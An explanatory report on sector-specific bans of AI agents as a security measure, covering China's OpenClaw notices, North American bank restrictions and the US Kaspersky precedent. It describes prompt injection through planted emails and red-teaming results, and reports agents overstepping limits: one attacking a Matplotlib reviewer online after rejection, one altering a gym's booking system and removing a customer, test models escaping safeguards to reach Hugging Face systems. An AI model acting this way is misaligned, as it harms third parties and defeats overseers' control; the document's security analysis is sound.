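# Sector-specific bans on AI agents as a security measure

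## What is an AI agent ban, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions, such as running programs, sending messages or moving money, with little step-by-step instruction. A sector-specific ban forbids a product or class of products in one kind of institution, such as banks, ministries or hospitals, but leaves it legal elsewhere. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted one popular agent, OpenClaw, in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, and some banks have begun to block agents on their own initiative. The usual reason is security, because an agent works with its user's access and can misuse that access if anything makes it go wrong.

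For years, institutions have banned ordinary software for security reasons, mostly because they distrusted its maker. AI agents also raise other worries, which are easiest to see by following an agent through an office task.

### From instruction to action

A clerk in a ministry's purchasing office might have forty unread emails from suppliers. With a chatbot, the clerk pastes in an email, asks for a draft answer, reads it and decides whether to send it. Nothing happens outside the chat window unless the clerk does it. With an agent, the clerk types a single instruction to compare each new invoice with the contract on file and write back to any supplier whose figures are wrong.

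A program around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, then runs a loop. It gives the model the clerk's instruction and a list of tools for reading mail, opening files and sending mail. The model first outputs a request to read the mailbox. The scaffolding carries out that request under the clerk's login and adds the text of the emails to the model's input. The model then outputs a request for a contract, and after that a reply to the supplier with a request to send it. The loop ends when the model outputs no more requests, and the clerk may have seen none of the steps. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also describes agents as a model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools, and notes that such systems can run with "little to no human oversight".

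When an AI agent makes a mistake, it may have already sent an email or changed a record, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only bad text that someone may or may not act on. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) calls this a move from "conversational" to "executive" systems, in which a failure can leave changes that nobody can undo.

OpenClaw takes the idea a good deal further than the clerk's mail assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. It is free and open-source, and by early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and usually relies on an outside company's model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*,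 divide it into five parts:

- a gateway, which receives messages and routes them;
- a runtime, which assembles the model's input and handles its output;
- a tool layer, which turns that output into actions on files, web pages and accounts;
- skills, which are add-ons for particular tasks, some of them written by strangers;
- stored sessions, which carry information from one piece of work into the next.

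Because of the stored sessions, a planted instruction can outlive the conversation in which it arrived.

OpenClaw's default settings matter as much as its parts. Ge, who examined the code in March 2026, found that OpenClaw wakes itself every thirty minutes unless the user changes the interval. Its rules of conduct are in a text file sent to the model with every call, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. In OpenClaw's *Security*, part of the project's documentation, the developers explain that the standard set-up runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, and that users must switch on the sandbox themselves. They say they chose to leave out approval prompts because OpenClaw is meant to be a personal assistant with one trusted owner. They also state that it does not provide a security barrier between people who share an agent but distrust one another.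 A ministry differs from that single-owner setting because it has hundreds of staff with different access rights and receives messages from strangers all day.

### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

The clerk's agent can open confidential contracts, read email from anyone, and send email itself. Each ability is ordinary, and the job needs all three. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out makes it easy for an attacker to steal the data.

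Suppose one of the forty emails comes from somebody posing as a supplier. Below the invoice, a passage addressed to the software asks it to attach rival bidders' contracts to the reply. A person would find the request absurd, but the model receives the clerk's instruction, the contract and the stranger's passage as one run of text, with no reliable marker of whose instructions to follow. If the model's output follows the passage, the scaffolding opens the files and sends them under the clerk's login, which has permission to do both. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email, as if its user had given them.

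Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. An agent that cannot open the contracts has little worth stealing, and one that reads only colleagues' messages is much harder for a stranger to reach. Cutting off the way out is difficult because, as Willison points out, an agent can leak data just by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. The rule of three covers only theft. An agent with no outbound channel could still delete the contract folder on a stranger's instruction.

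The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains that this fix does not work for prompt injection because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The available defences try to add one. The NCSC prefers to class the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with high privileges that somebody with low privileges can persuade to act for them. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC also said such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the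 way SQL injection can be.

Real products have been vulnerable to such attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which emails with planted instructions could make it send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Willison lists more than a dozen similar findings against well-known products since 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the specific route by which data could leave. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant.

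The broadest test was a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once. One success in thousands of tries was enough to count, and the models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded. But an attacker who can send email for free can make thousands of tries, and attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too.

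### Three dangers

Those who impose a ban may fear more than prompt injection. Supplier risk is the danger that the maker of a product, or a state with power over the maker, uses it against its customers. In the purchasing office, the agent's vendor could quietly copy the contracts or, on a government's orders, ship an update that sabotages the mail system. Hijacking risk is the danger that an outsider takes over an honestly made agent, for example through the false supplier's email or a malicious add-on. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes another scenario, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent. The Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote the paper with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In its scenario, the attacker gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments,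 and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record.

Agent-initiated harm is damage from actions that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a server running and switches off security updates because they cause restarts. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of a real case at a gym. A customer wanted a place in a class, and an AI assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

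Existing classifications are similar to this division but not identical. NIST, the US standards agency, separates adversarial attacks, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. The think tank America First Policy Institute lists poisoned models, hijacked agents and misbehaving ones. Both classifications cover technical failures, but supplier risk is broader, because a vendor that already receives its customers' documents can read them without a backdoor.

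The distinction matters because each danger calls for a different remedy. Governments that banned ordinary software mostly feared the supplier. When US agencies had to remove antivirus programs made by the Russian company Kaspersky, the worry was what the Russian state might make the company do. Switching to a rival product from a trusted country addressed that worry, at least in principle. Switching agents does much less against hijacking. A domestic agent with access to the same mailbox and contracts, and the same permission to send email, has the same weakness, because it comes from how models treat text and how much the agent can reach.

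Restrictions on agents are mostly aimed at these newer dangers. Chinese authorities, for instance, cited the unauthorised deletion and leaking of data when they acted against OpenClaw, whose code anybody can inspect. Supplier risk remains, since the company that runs the model may receive the text of every email the agent reads. The choice of product also affects the risk of hijacking. CAISI reports that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and an agent that runs commands without asking is riskier than one that asks. Banning a single product can therefore make sense if its defaults are unsafe, provided that staff do not switch to another product with the same defaults.

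### What a ban can forbid

A ban can target a named product, a country of origin, or a function. A ban on a named product is simple to write and check, but product names can change quickly. OpenClaw had three names within a single week of January 2026, and anyone may copy its code and rename it. A ban by country of origin suits supplier risk but fits agents badly, because an Austrian's open-source program can call a Chinese or an American model and load add-ons from anywhere. A ban by function, such as one on any software that sends messages or changes records without a person's confirmation, matches the danger most closely, but it has to define which software counts as an agent. NIST's inquiry left out chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously. Yet EchoLeak affected an office assistant, which suggests that a ban by function may cover some software that many institutions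 already own.

A ban can forbid buying, installing, connecting or using an AI agent. A ban on buying doesn't cover free downloads. A ban on installing doesn't cover an agent that runs on someone else's server and logs in through the web, but a ban on connecting does, because it bars agents from the institution's systems wherever they run. A ban on use is the broadest of the four and probably the hardest to observe.

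A ban also raises the question of whose devices it covers. A ministry can control an internal agent, which it deploys for its own work, and to a large extent the computers on its desks. It has less control over a clerk's own phone, where unsanctioned use (use against the institution's rules or without its knowledge) is harder to see. It has the least control over a third-party agent, which is run by a customer or outside firm and connects to the institution's systems remotely, as in the case of the gym, which had deployed no agent itself.

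Exceptions can turn a ban into a different kind of rule. A ban may exempt security researchers, a test network or a class of harmless tasks. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and an institution that made this advice a rule would have a ban with a very large exception. If exceptions require permission case by case, the ban is an approval requirement.

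An approval requirement forbids use of an agent until a named authority has agreed to it. The clerk could use the agent only after the ministry's security office had examined and approved the request.

Sandboxing lets an agent work but sets technical limits on the files, networks and credentials it can use and the actions it can take. The clerk's agent might be able to open only the invoices and the matching contracts, and leave its replies in a drafts folder for the clerk to send.

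Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation met a published standard when the assessor examined it. It covers the version and settings the assessor saw, and an update may change both.

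## Who has restricted AI agents so far, and what did they forbid?

Nearly all the known restrictions on AI agents date from 2026. The widest came in March, when the Chinese state restricted a single product, OpenClaw, in government offices and state-owned companies. In October, several large banks in the United States and Canada began blocking the agents that customers use to manage their accounts. Some technology companies and open-source projects have also made rules on agents for their staff and contributors. Institutions often imposed these restrictions privately, through internal notices and changes to login systems, so press reports are often the only record of what they forbade.

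### China's notices on OpenClaw

By early March 2026, OpenClaw was a craze in China. People called running it "raising a lobster", after the program's mascot. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, described people queueing to have it installed on their laptops. Baptista reported for Reuters that children and retirees, as well as developers, came to a set-up session run by the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen.

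Local governments in China wanted to build an industry on OpenClaw. On 7 March Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures to support businesses that use it, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi followed on 9 March. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026), Longgang's draft offered project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan. The Wuxi zone offered subsidies of up to 5 million yuan. Longgang also announced "lobster service zones" that would install the program for free, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

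In the same days, state institutions were receiving notices to keep OpenClaw off their computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) carried the news on 11 March, and ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reproduced Bloomberg's full account. It rests on people familiar with the matter who asked not to be named. They described several different instructions:

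- Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received warnings not to install OpenClaw on office devices.
- Several of them also had to tell their superiors about any copies they had already installed, for a security check and possible removal.
- Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies, could not install it on office computers or on personal phones using the company's network.
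- Other notices required only prior approval.
- One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

One of two Reuters sources said regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other worked at a government agency that had warned staff about the risks and advised them not to install it, but had not banned it outright. Some institutions therefore banned OpenClaw, some required approval, and at least one only advised against it, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is too simple.

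The rule on personal phones is unusual. An employer can see and block some of what a phone does on the office network, but not once the phone switches to mobile data. Bloomberg's sources described a ban that covered roughly what the employer could control technically. The version Reuters heard covered personal devices in general and would depend much more on staff obeying it. A ban on soldiers' relatives, which only one person described, would extend to people who don't work for the institution.

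It isn't clear which authority wrote the notices. Bloomberg doesn't name one, and Reuters' source referred only to "regulators". Both agencies contacted the industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, but neither replied immediately.

The stated reason was data security. Reuters reported that central regulators and state media had repeatedly warned that OpenClaw could leak, delete or misuse a user's data once it had permission to operate on a device. Those warnings cover both hijacking risk and agent-initiated harm, but supplier risk is less evident in them. OpenClaw's Austrian developer had joined the American company OpenAI in February, and Bloomberg linked the curbs to Beijing's long-standing worry about foreign access to Chinese data. However, neither news agency described a notice that gave the program's foreign origin as the reason.

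Little is known about compliance. The duty to report existing copies suggests that the authorities expected to find some, but neither account gives the number found or removed. Reuters called the extent of the ban unclear and noted that parts of the state were still promoting the software. Futian, another Shenzhen district, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants, and a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had just held an OpenClaw training session that thousands attended. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond very quickly to new technology, but that the adoption of agents was "still outpacing them".

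### Guidance for everyone else

The notices applied to state institutions. For other users, Chinese authorities published advice on how to run OpenClaw more safely. Over four months, that advice expanded from a warning about that product to general guidelines for agents.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued its guidance in the same week as the notices. According to Tom's Hardware, it said users should run only the latest official version, keep it off the open internet as far as possible, and grant it only the permissions it needs. They should not use copies from third-party sites, run the installation from an administrator account, add skills that ask for passwords, or turn off the logs. The guidance also warned that connecting chat apps to OpenClaw could give it too much power to read, change and delete files. Chat apps are the normal way to give OpenClaw instructions,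 so a user who heeded that warning would lose much of its convenience.

China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, also published a warning about OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) summarised it on 16 March, saying that weak default settings combined with high-level permissions could let attackers take over a machine, and that finance and energy were among the sectors most exposed. On 22 March, CNCERT and a national cybersecurity association issued recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, noted that many installations were open to the public internet. According to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, ordinary users were advised to install the program on a dedicated device or a virtual machine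 (a simulated computer inside a real one). This is a simple form of sandboxing, although the agent can still damage whatever its accounts can reach.

Some institutions relayed this kind of advice without adding a ban. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on safe use, lists exposure to the internet, prompt injection, mistaken deletions and malicious skills. The craze had also led strangers to charge for installing OpenClaw, and the notice warns that they might plant a back door. Singapore's government also chose advice over a ban. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) credits such agents with "real productivity benefits", warns of serious risks, and directs readers to an official case study on using OpenClaw responsibly.

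China's next step was a draft standard. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, consulted on it from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). The draft covered "OpenClaw-type" agents, which MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes as open-source agents like OpenClaw. Two days after the consultation closed, CNCERT issued another advisory on OpenClaw, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026).

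TC260 released the final guidelines on 1 July, with OpenClaw removed from the title. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, they cover the secure assessment, deployment, operation and retirement of "intelligent agents" in general. The change makes sense because large Chinese companies were already offering their own versions of OpenClaw. The guidelines are voluntary, and the law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as practical guidance "rather than binding regulation".

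Meanwhile, regulated institutions had begun to test such agents. AIIA (2026), a guide from China's artificial intelligence industry alliance, describes pilots of OpenClaw-type agents in finance, manufacturing and government. The institutions ran the agents on their own systems, on isolated internal networks and with minimal permissions. Tencent's cloud business, which has an interest in such pilots going ahead, helped write the guide. Even so, the pilots suggest that the March notices did not keep this kind of software out of banking and government altogether.

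### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission and industry ministry published the country's first national policy on AI agents, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation together with the official questions and answers.

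The main purpose of the Opinions is to spread agents through the economy. They support an earlier State Council plan for more than 70 per cent of users to adopt AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 areas of use. They include medical diagnosis, the power grid, credit decisions, government approvals and the preparation of court files, all areas where a security-minded regulator might have been expected to prohibit agents.

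The Opinions do call for limits on what an agent may decide. They sort decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that an agent may make once the user has authorised it;
- decisions that an agent may make on its own.

Users must keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and to make the final decision, and the agent must stay within its authorisation. The Opinions don't assign particular actions to levels. For the purchasing clerk's agent, reading an invoice might belong to the lowest level and changing a supplier's bank details to the highest, but until a regulator or standards committee specifies this, each developer or institution can decide for itself.

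The Opinions also divide uses by sector. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and each sector's regulator are to decide which uses are permissible. They can require developers to register products, submit them for testing and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk fields, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions also encourage third-party testing and certification, and mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security.

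The power to decide which uses are permissible comes closest to a sector-specific ban. A banking regulator could allow agents to flag suspicious transactions, for example, and forbid them to move money. But the Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, and some of their categories overlap. An agent that sorts email in a state bank does office work in what is presumably a sensitive sector, yet the Opinions give "office work" as an example of a lower-risk field, although the March notices were about office computers. Finance is also missing from the list of sectors for mandatory standards, although the largest banks received the March notices.

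The Opinions are not binding law. The translated text contains no effective date or penalties, and many of its provisions are instructions for officials to "explore", "study" or "support" something. Xinhua calls them guidelines. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls them a policy document and says China does not yet have dedicated rules for AI agents. Agents must still comply with general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and with existing rules on AI-generated content. China's rules for AI services that offer emotional companionship took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, and the claim that the Opinions became enforceable on that date seems to come from confusing the two measures.

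The Opinions carry no penalties, but they can still matter to state-controlled institutions. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises the view of Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, that they are meant for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies. Wang reads them as rules for running pilots and introducing agents. Apart from the platform companies, much the same institutions had received notices about OpenClaw two months earlier.

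The Opinions don't mention OpenClaw or withdraw the notices. A state bank could follow both the Opinions and the notices by keeping the public version of OpenClaw off its computers while testing an approved agent on an isolated network. On that reading, China restricted uncontrolled use of an agent by staff and did not aim to ban all agents from banks and ministries.

### Customers' agents at North American banks

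Customers of the banks in the United States and Canada were giving agents their usernames and passwords so the agents could check balances, pay bills or move money. A bank cannot uninstall a third-party agent, so it can only refuse the connection.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that major US banks were detecting these agents inside customer accounts. Morgan Stanley had begun to block them from its platforms, according to sources familiar with the decision. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. Banks were rewriting their terms of service too, although most already required a human to log in to the account. A bank could therefore consider an agent unauthorised even if the account's owner had given it full permission.

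Bank executives worried mainly about what an agent might do with a customer's login, particularly if the customer had authorised it to buy things or transfer funds. Some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres, or that appeared to take actions the customer had not asked for. One executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had "gone rogue", which makes any count of rogue agents doubtful.

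A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with the report that Morgan Stanley was blocking third-party agents, since a bank can block software before any of it misbehaves, but it means the block is not evidence of an incident there. The accounts of agents acting on their own come from unnamed people, and Mills does not say which banks were involved or whether any customer lost money.

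According to Mills, most of the banks had authorised read-only access for agents or were moving towards it. An agent with this access can see a customer's balances and transactions but cannot make a payment or change the account. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. It addresses the fear of unwanted transfers but protects privacy less, since a hijacked agent could still leak the statements it reads.

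Two Canadian banks have publicly confirmed restrictions on AI agents. On 28 October, an RBC spokesperson said the bank would block third-party personal agents from directly accessing its "authenticated" digital services (those behind a login), including online banking, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). BMO said it does not permit AI agents to access its digital services or carry out transactions. As worded, BMO's rule is broader, because it could also cover an agent that only reads the bank's public website. Neither statement mentioned read-only access. TD, CIBC, National Bank and Scotiabank had not commented by the time of the report.

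Both banks said they were protecting clients. RBC acknowledged that the block might disappoint the "small portion" of clients who used such tools. If the portion is indeed small, the ban affected few clients when it began, but it will affect more if more of them come to rely on agents. Several US executives told Mills that they expected customers to want agents and that banks would need to find a middle ground.

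Mills and The Canadian Press both describe decisions by the banks themselves, and neither mentions an order from a regulator. In China, by contrast, the authorities issued the instructions. Banks that set their own rules can relax them whenever they like, and a customer who wants to use an agent may be able to switch to a bank that allows one. Neither report includes figures on how many agents the banks have stopped or how many still get through.

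### The banks' own agents

A month later, the banks were also tightening limits on their own agents. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, they were responding to an incident outside banking, in which experimental OpenAI models escaped the safeguards around a test and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. Several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems.

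Before an agent starts work, banks now give it fewer credentials and restrict the systems and activities open to it. They are also adding agents to the programs that manage staff identities and access rights, so that an agent has defined permissions much as an employee does. While the agent is running, banks limit how long it can work and block its access to passwords and records. They are improving their ability to detect and stop harmful activity, and they keep the environments where they test agents separate from the systems that handle daily business. If they have to shut an agent down, backup plans should keep operations going.

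These measures are sandboxing, with some monitoring and contingency planning, rather than bans. They suit cases where the bank controls both the agent and the systems around it, so the same banks can forbid customers' agents and keep using their own. However, one source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models, so some banks may be holding back from new models without any formal rule.

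The evidence for these measures is limited. Four people familiar with the matter described the general move to limit access, but only one or two described each of the more specific measures. Reuters wrote of "several large and mid-sized" banks, so the measures may be far from universal. The public also cannot check whether a bank has applied a limit it adopted internally.

### Technology companies and open-source projects

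South Korean technology companies restricted OpenClaw before the Chinese state did. In February 2026 Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, told its staff not to use OpenClaw on the company network or work devices, saying it wanted to protect company information. The internet company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Karrot introduced similar restrictions. These rules applied to employees' use of OpenClaw and did not stop the companies from developing their own agents.

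The Chinese technology company Alibaba banned an agent for a different reason, supplier risk. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reported in July that the company had forbidden staff to use Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, and listed it as "high-risk" software. According to Shen, Alibaba acted after discovering that Anthropic had used hidden code to track Chinese users. Alibaba offered its own version of OpenClaw, so it objected to one maker and not to agents in general.

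Open-source projects, in which volunteers maintain software that anyone can use and change, have allowed AI as a tool but not as an independent contributor. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning source code into working programs, lets people write contributions with AI, but a person must read and check the result before asking anyone else to review it. The project also bars agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The main concern is volunteer reviewers' time. An agent can produce proposals much faster than people can check them, and if nobody has read a proposal before it arrives, the project's reviewers must do all the checking.

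In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the plotting library Matplotlib, turned down a code change because an OpenClaw agent had submitted it and the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Matplotlib's rule was meant only to keep out agents' code, and it did, but the project had no control over what the agent did elsewhere on the internet.

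Restrictions aimed specifically at agents are harder to find in other critical sectors. In February 2026, the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on members' work devices because it was worried about data being sent to outside servers, but this covered writing and summarising assistants, not agents. Chinese authorities have both warned about agents and encouraged their use in energy, health care and the courts. CNCERT named energy as a sector at risk from OpenClaw, and two months later the Opinions promoted agents for running the power grid.

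### The restrictions compared

The table includes the Opinions because they may lead to binding sector rules, although they forbid nothing by themselves.

| Who and when | What they restricted | Danger named | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao, Naver and Karrot, February 2026 | Staff use of OpenClaw at work | Loss of company information | No public figures |
| Chinese authorities, March 2026 | Installing OpenClaw in agencies, state firms and large banks; some notices banned it, others required approval or gave advice | Leaks, deletion and misuse of data | Some institutions had to report existing copies; extent unclear |
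| Three Chinese central bodies, May 2026 (the Opinions) | Nothing directly; regulators are to decide which uses sensitive sectors may allow | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, loss of control | Not applicable: policy document without penalties |
| Alibaba, July 2026 | Staff use of Claude Code | Hidden tracking by the supplier | No public figures |
| Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, October 2026 | Customers' agents connecting to accounts; most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it | Actions the customer did not ask for; shared passwords | Banks struggle to tell agents from people; Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents |
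| RBC and BMO, October 2026 | Customers' agents connecting to online banking | Security of clients and their information | RBC says few clients use such agents |
| Several US banks, November 2026 | Access, credentials and running time of the banks' own agents | Agents escaping their limits | Known only from unnamed sources |
| LLVM and Matplotlib, by February 2026 | Contributions from agents without a responsible human | Burden on volunteer reviewers | Matplotlib refused an agent's code; the agent then attacked the reviewer online |

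## Did the US bans on Kaspersky remove the software and the risk?

There is little public information about whether anyone obeyed the restrictions on AI agents, but the older US bans on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky are much better documented. In 2017 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove the software, and in 2024 it barred Kaspersky from selling or updating it anywhere in the country. Agencies had to report what they found, Congress questioned officials in public, government auditors reviewed the results, and a private firm measured how many organisations still seemed to be using the software.

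### The 2017 directive

Antivirus software has to be able to open almost any file on a computer. It compares files with signatures, which are patterns typical of malicious code, and the maker keeps sending out new ones. Kaspersky's products could also send data about suspicious files back to the company. Someone who controlled the signatures could therefore make the software look for something else, such as documents that mention a secret project. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the order that later banned sales, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Kaspersky could change its threat indicators daily and use them to search for sensitive information.

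On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. Two months later Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, explained the reasons at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, published as *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018). She said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept communications crossing Russian networks, and that attackers could exploit the deep access antivirus software has.

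DHS did not accuse Kaspersky of spying. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). The law did not require her to prove misuse. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the department give agencies compulsory orders against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, according to DHS's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017).

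CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the text published by DHS's cybersecurity agency, gave agencies three deadlines:

1. Within 30 days, they had to search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they had found, on how many machines, and how they had searched.
2. Within 60 days, they had to submit a removal plan with a timetable, the costs, any replacement product and any security functions that removal would affect.
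3. At 90 days, they had to begin removal, and then report every 30 days until they had finished.

The directive covered systems that contractors ran for an agency. It left out national security systems, some military and intelligence systems, and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

Kaspersky got a formal chance to reply only after DHS issued the directive. The founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote to DHS in July 2017 to offer information, and DHS answered in August that it would be in touch. The company heard nothing more until the directive. It then had 45 days from official publication to respond, later extended by a week, and DHS planned to decide by mid-December, about when agencies had to begin removing the software. A convincing reply could in theory have stopped the removal, but at the November hearing Manfra said that some agencies had already gone ahead with it while DHS's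 lawyers were still reading the company's reply.

The company also offered its source code for inspection, which Manfra said would not be enough. Like certification, an inspection would not have covered later updates.

In December 2017 Congress passed a broader ban. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". Kaspersky sued over both measures and lost. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel, writing for the appeals court, held that the law was a precaution and not a punishment, and that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". Kaspersky had argued that the government could have excluded it from future contracts instead, but Tatel replied that this would have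 left the copies already on federal computers in place.

### What the agencies found

By the hearing on 14 November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported the results of their search for Kaspersky software. About 15 per cent of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found it. The six that had not reported were very small, some with six to ten staff, and DHS was helping them. Manfra gave no total for machines, so the 15 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much software there was to remove.

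Federal agencies probably had little Kaspersky software to remove. Manfra first heard concerns about the company around 2014, and said that the more security-minded agencies and those with access to classified briefings had acted before the directive. The Defense Department, much of which the directive did not cover, searched its systems anyway and found no copies. The district court cited a company declaration that federal licences were worth less than $54,000 in September 2017, about 0.03 per cent of Kaspersky's US sales.

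The licence figure may miss some copies, because Kaspersky software often came bundled with other purchases. NASA had no record of buying the software but found it preinstalled on a small number of machines between 2013 and August 2017. Purchase records are little help in finding such copies, so an agency has to examine its computers and network traffic.

The count came from agencies' reports, but two DHS systems helped agencies search for Kaspersky software and gave DHS something to compare with the reports. The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme helps agencies see what is on their networks. NASA's chief information officer, Renee Wynn, said that before those tools arrived the agency had only a fragmented view of its more than 160,000 components. The second system, Einstein, monitors network traffic at federal agencies. Antivirus software regularly contacts its maker for updates,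 so when DHS's sensors detected a connection to a Kaspersky address, somebody at that agency was probably running a copy.

By April 2018 every civilian agency had either declared that it had no Kaspersky products or removed them, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. DHS closed the directive in July. But GAO found that DHS had relied on the agencies' own reports, although it had said in the directive that it would also use "independent validation measures". Officials said they had no automated way to check inside agencies' networks and too few people to do it by hand. This seems to conflict with Manfra's account of the sensors. Perhaps DHS could use the sensors to detect a remaining copy at an agency, but not to confirm that every machine was clean.

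GAO also examined a random sample of 12 agencies. Ten reported that they had found no Kaspersky products. The other two had found some and removed them. Both had finished by 6 December 2017, about a week before agencies were required to begin removal. This supports the official account, although the auditors relied on documents and interviews and did not search the agencies' machines.

Agencies did all this without the threat of a fine. Manfra told the committee that DHS had issued six such directives and had never needed to take enforcement action. "We don't have the authority to slap some fine on," she said in 2018, according to FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019). Compliance was probably easier because few agencies had the software and other antivirus products could replace it.

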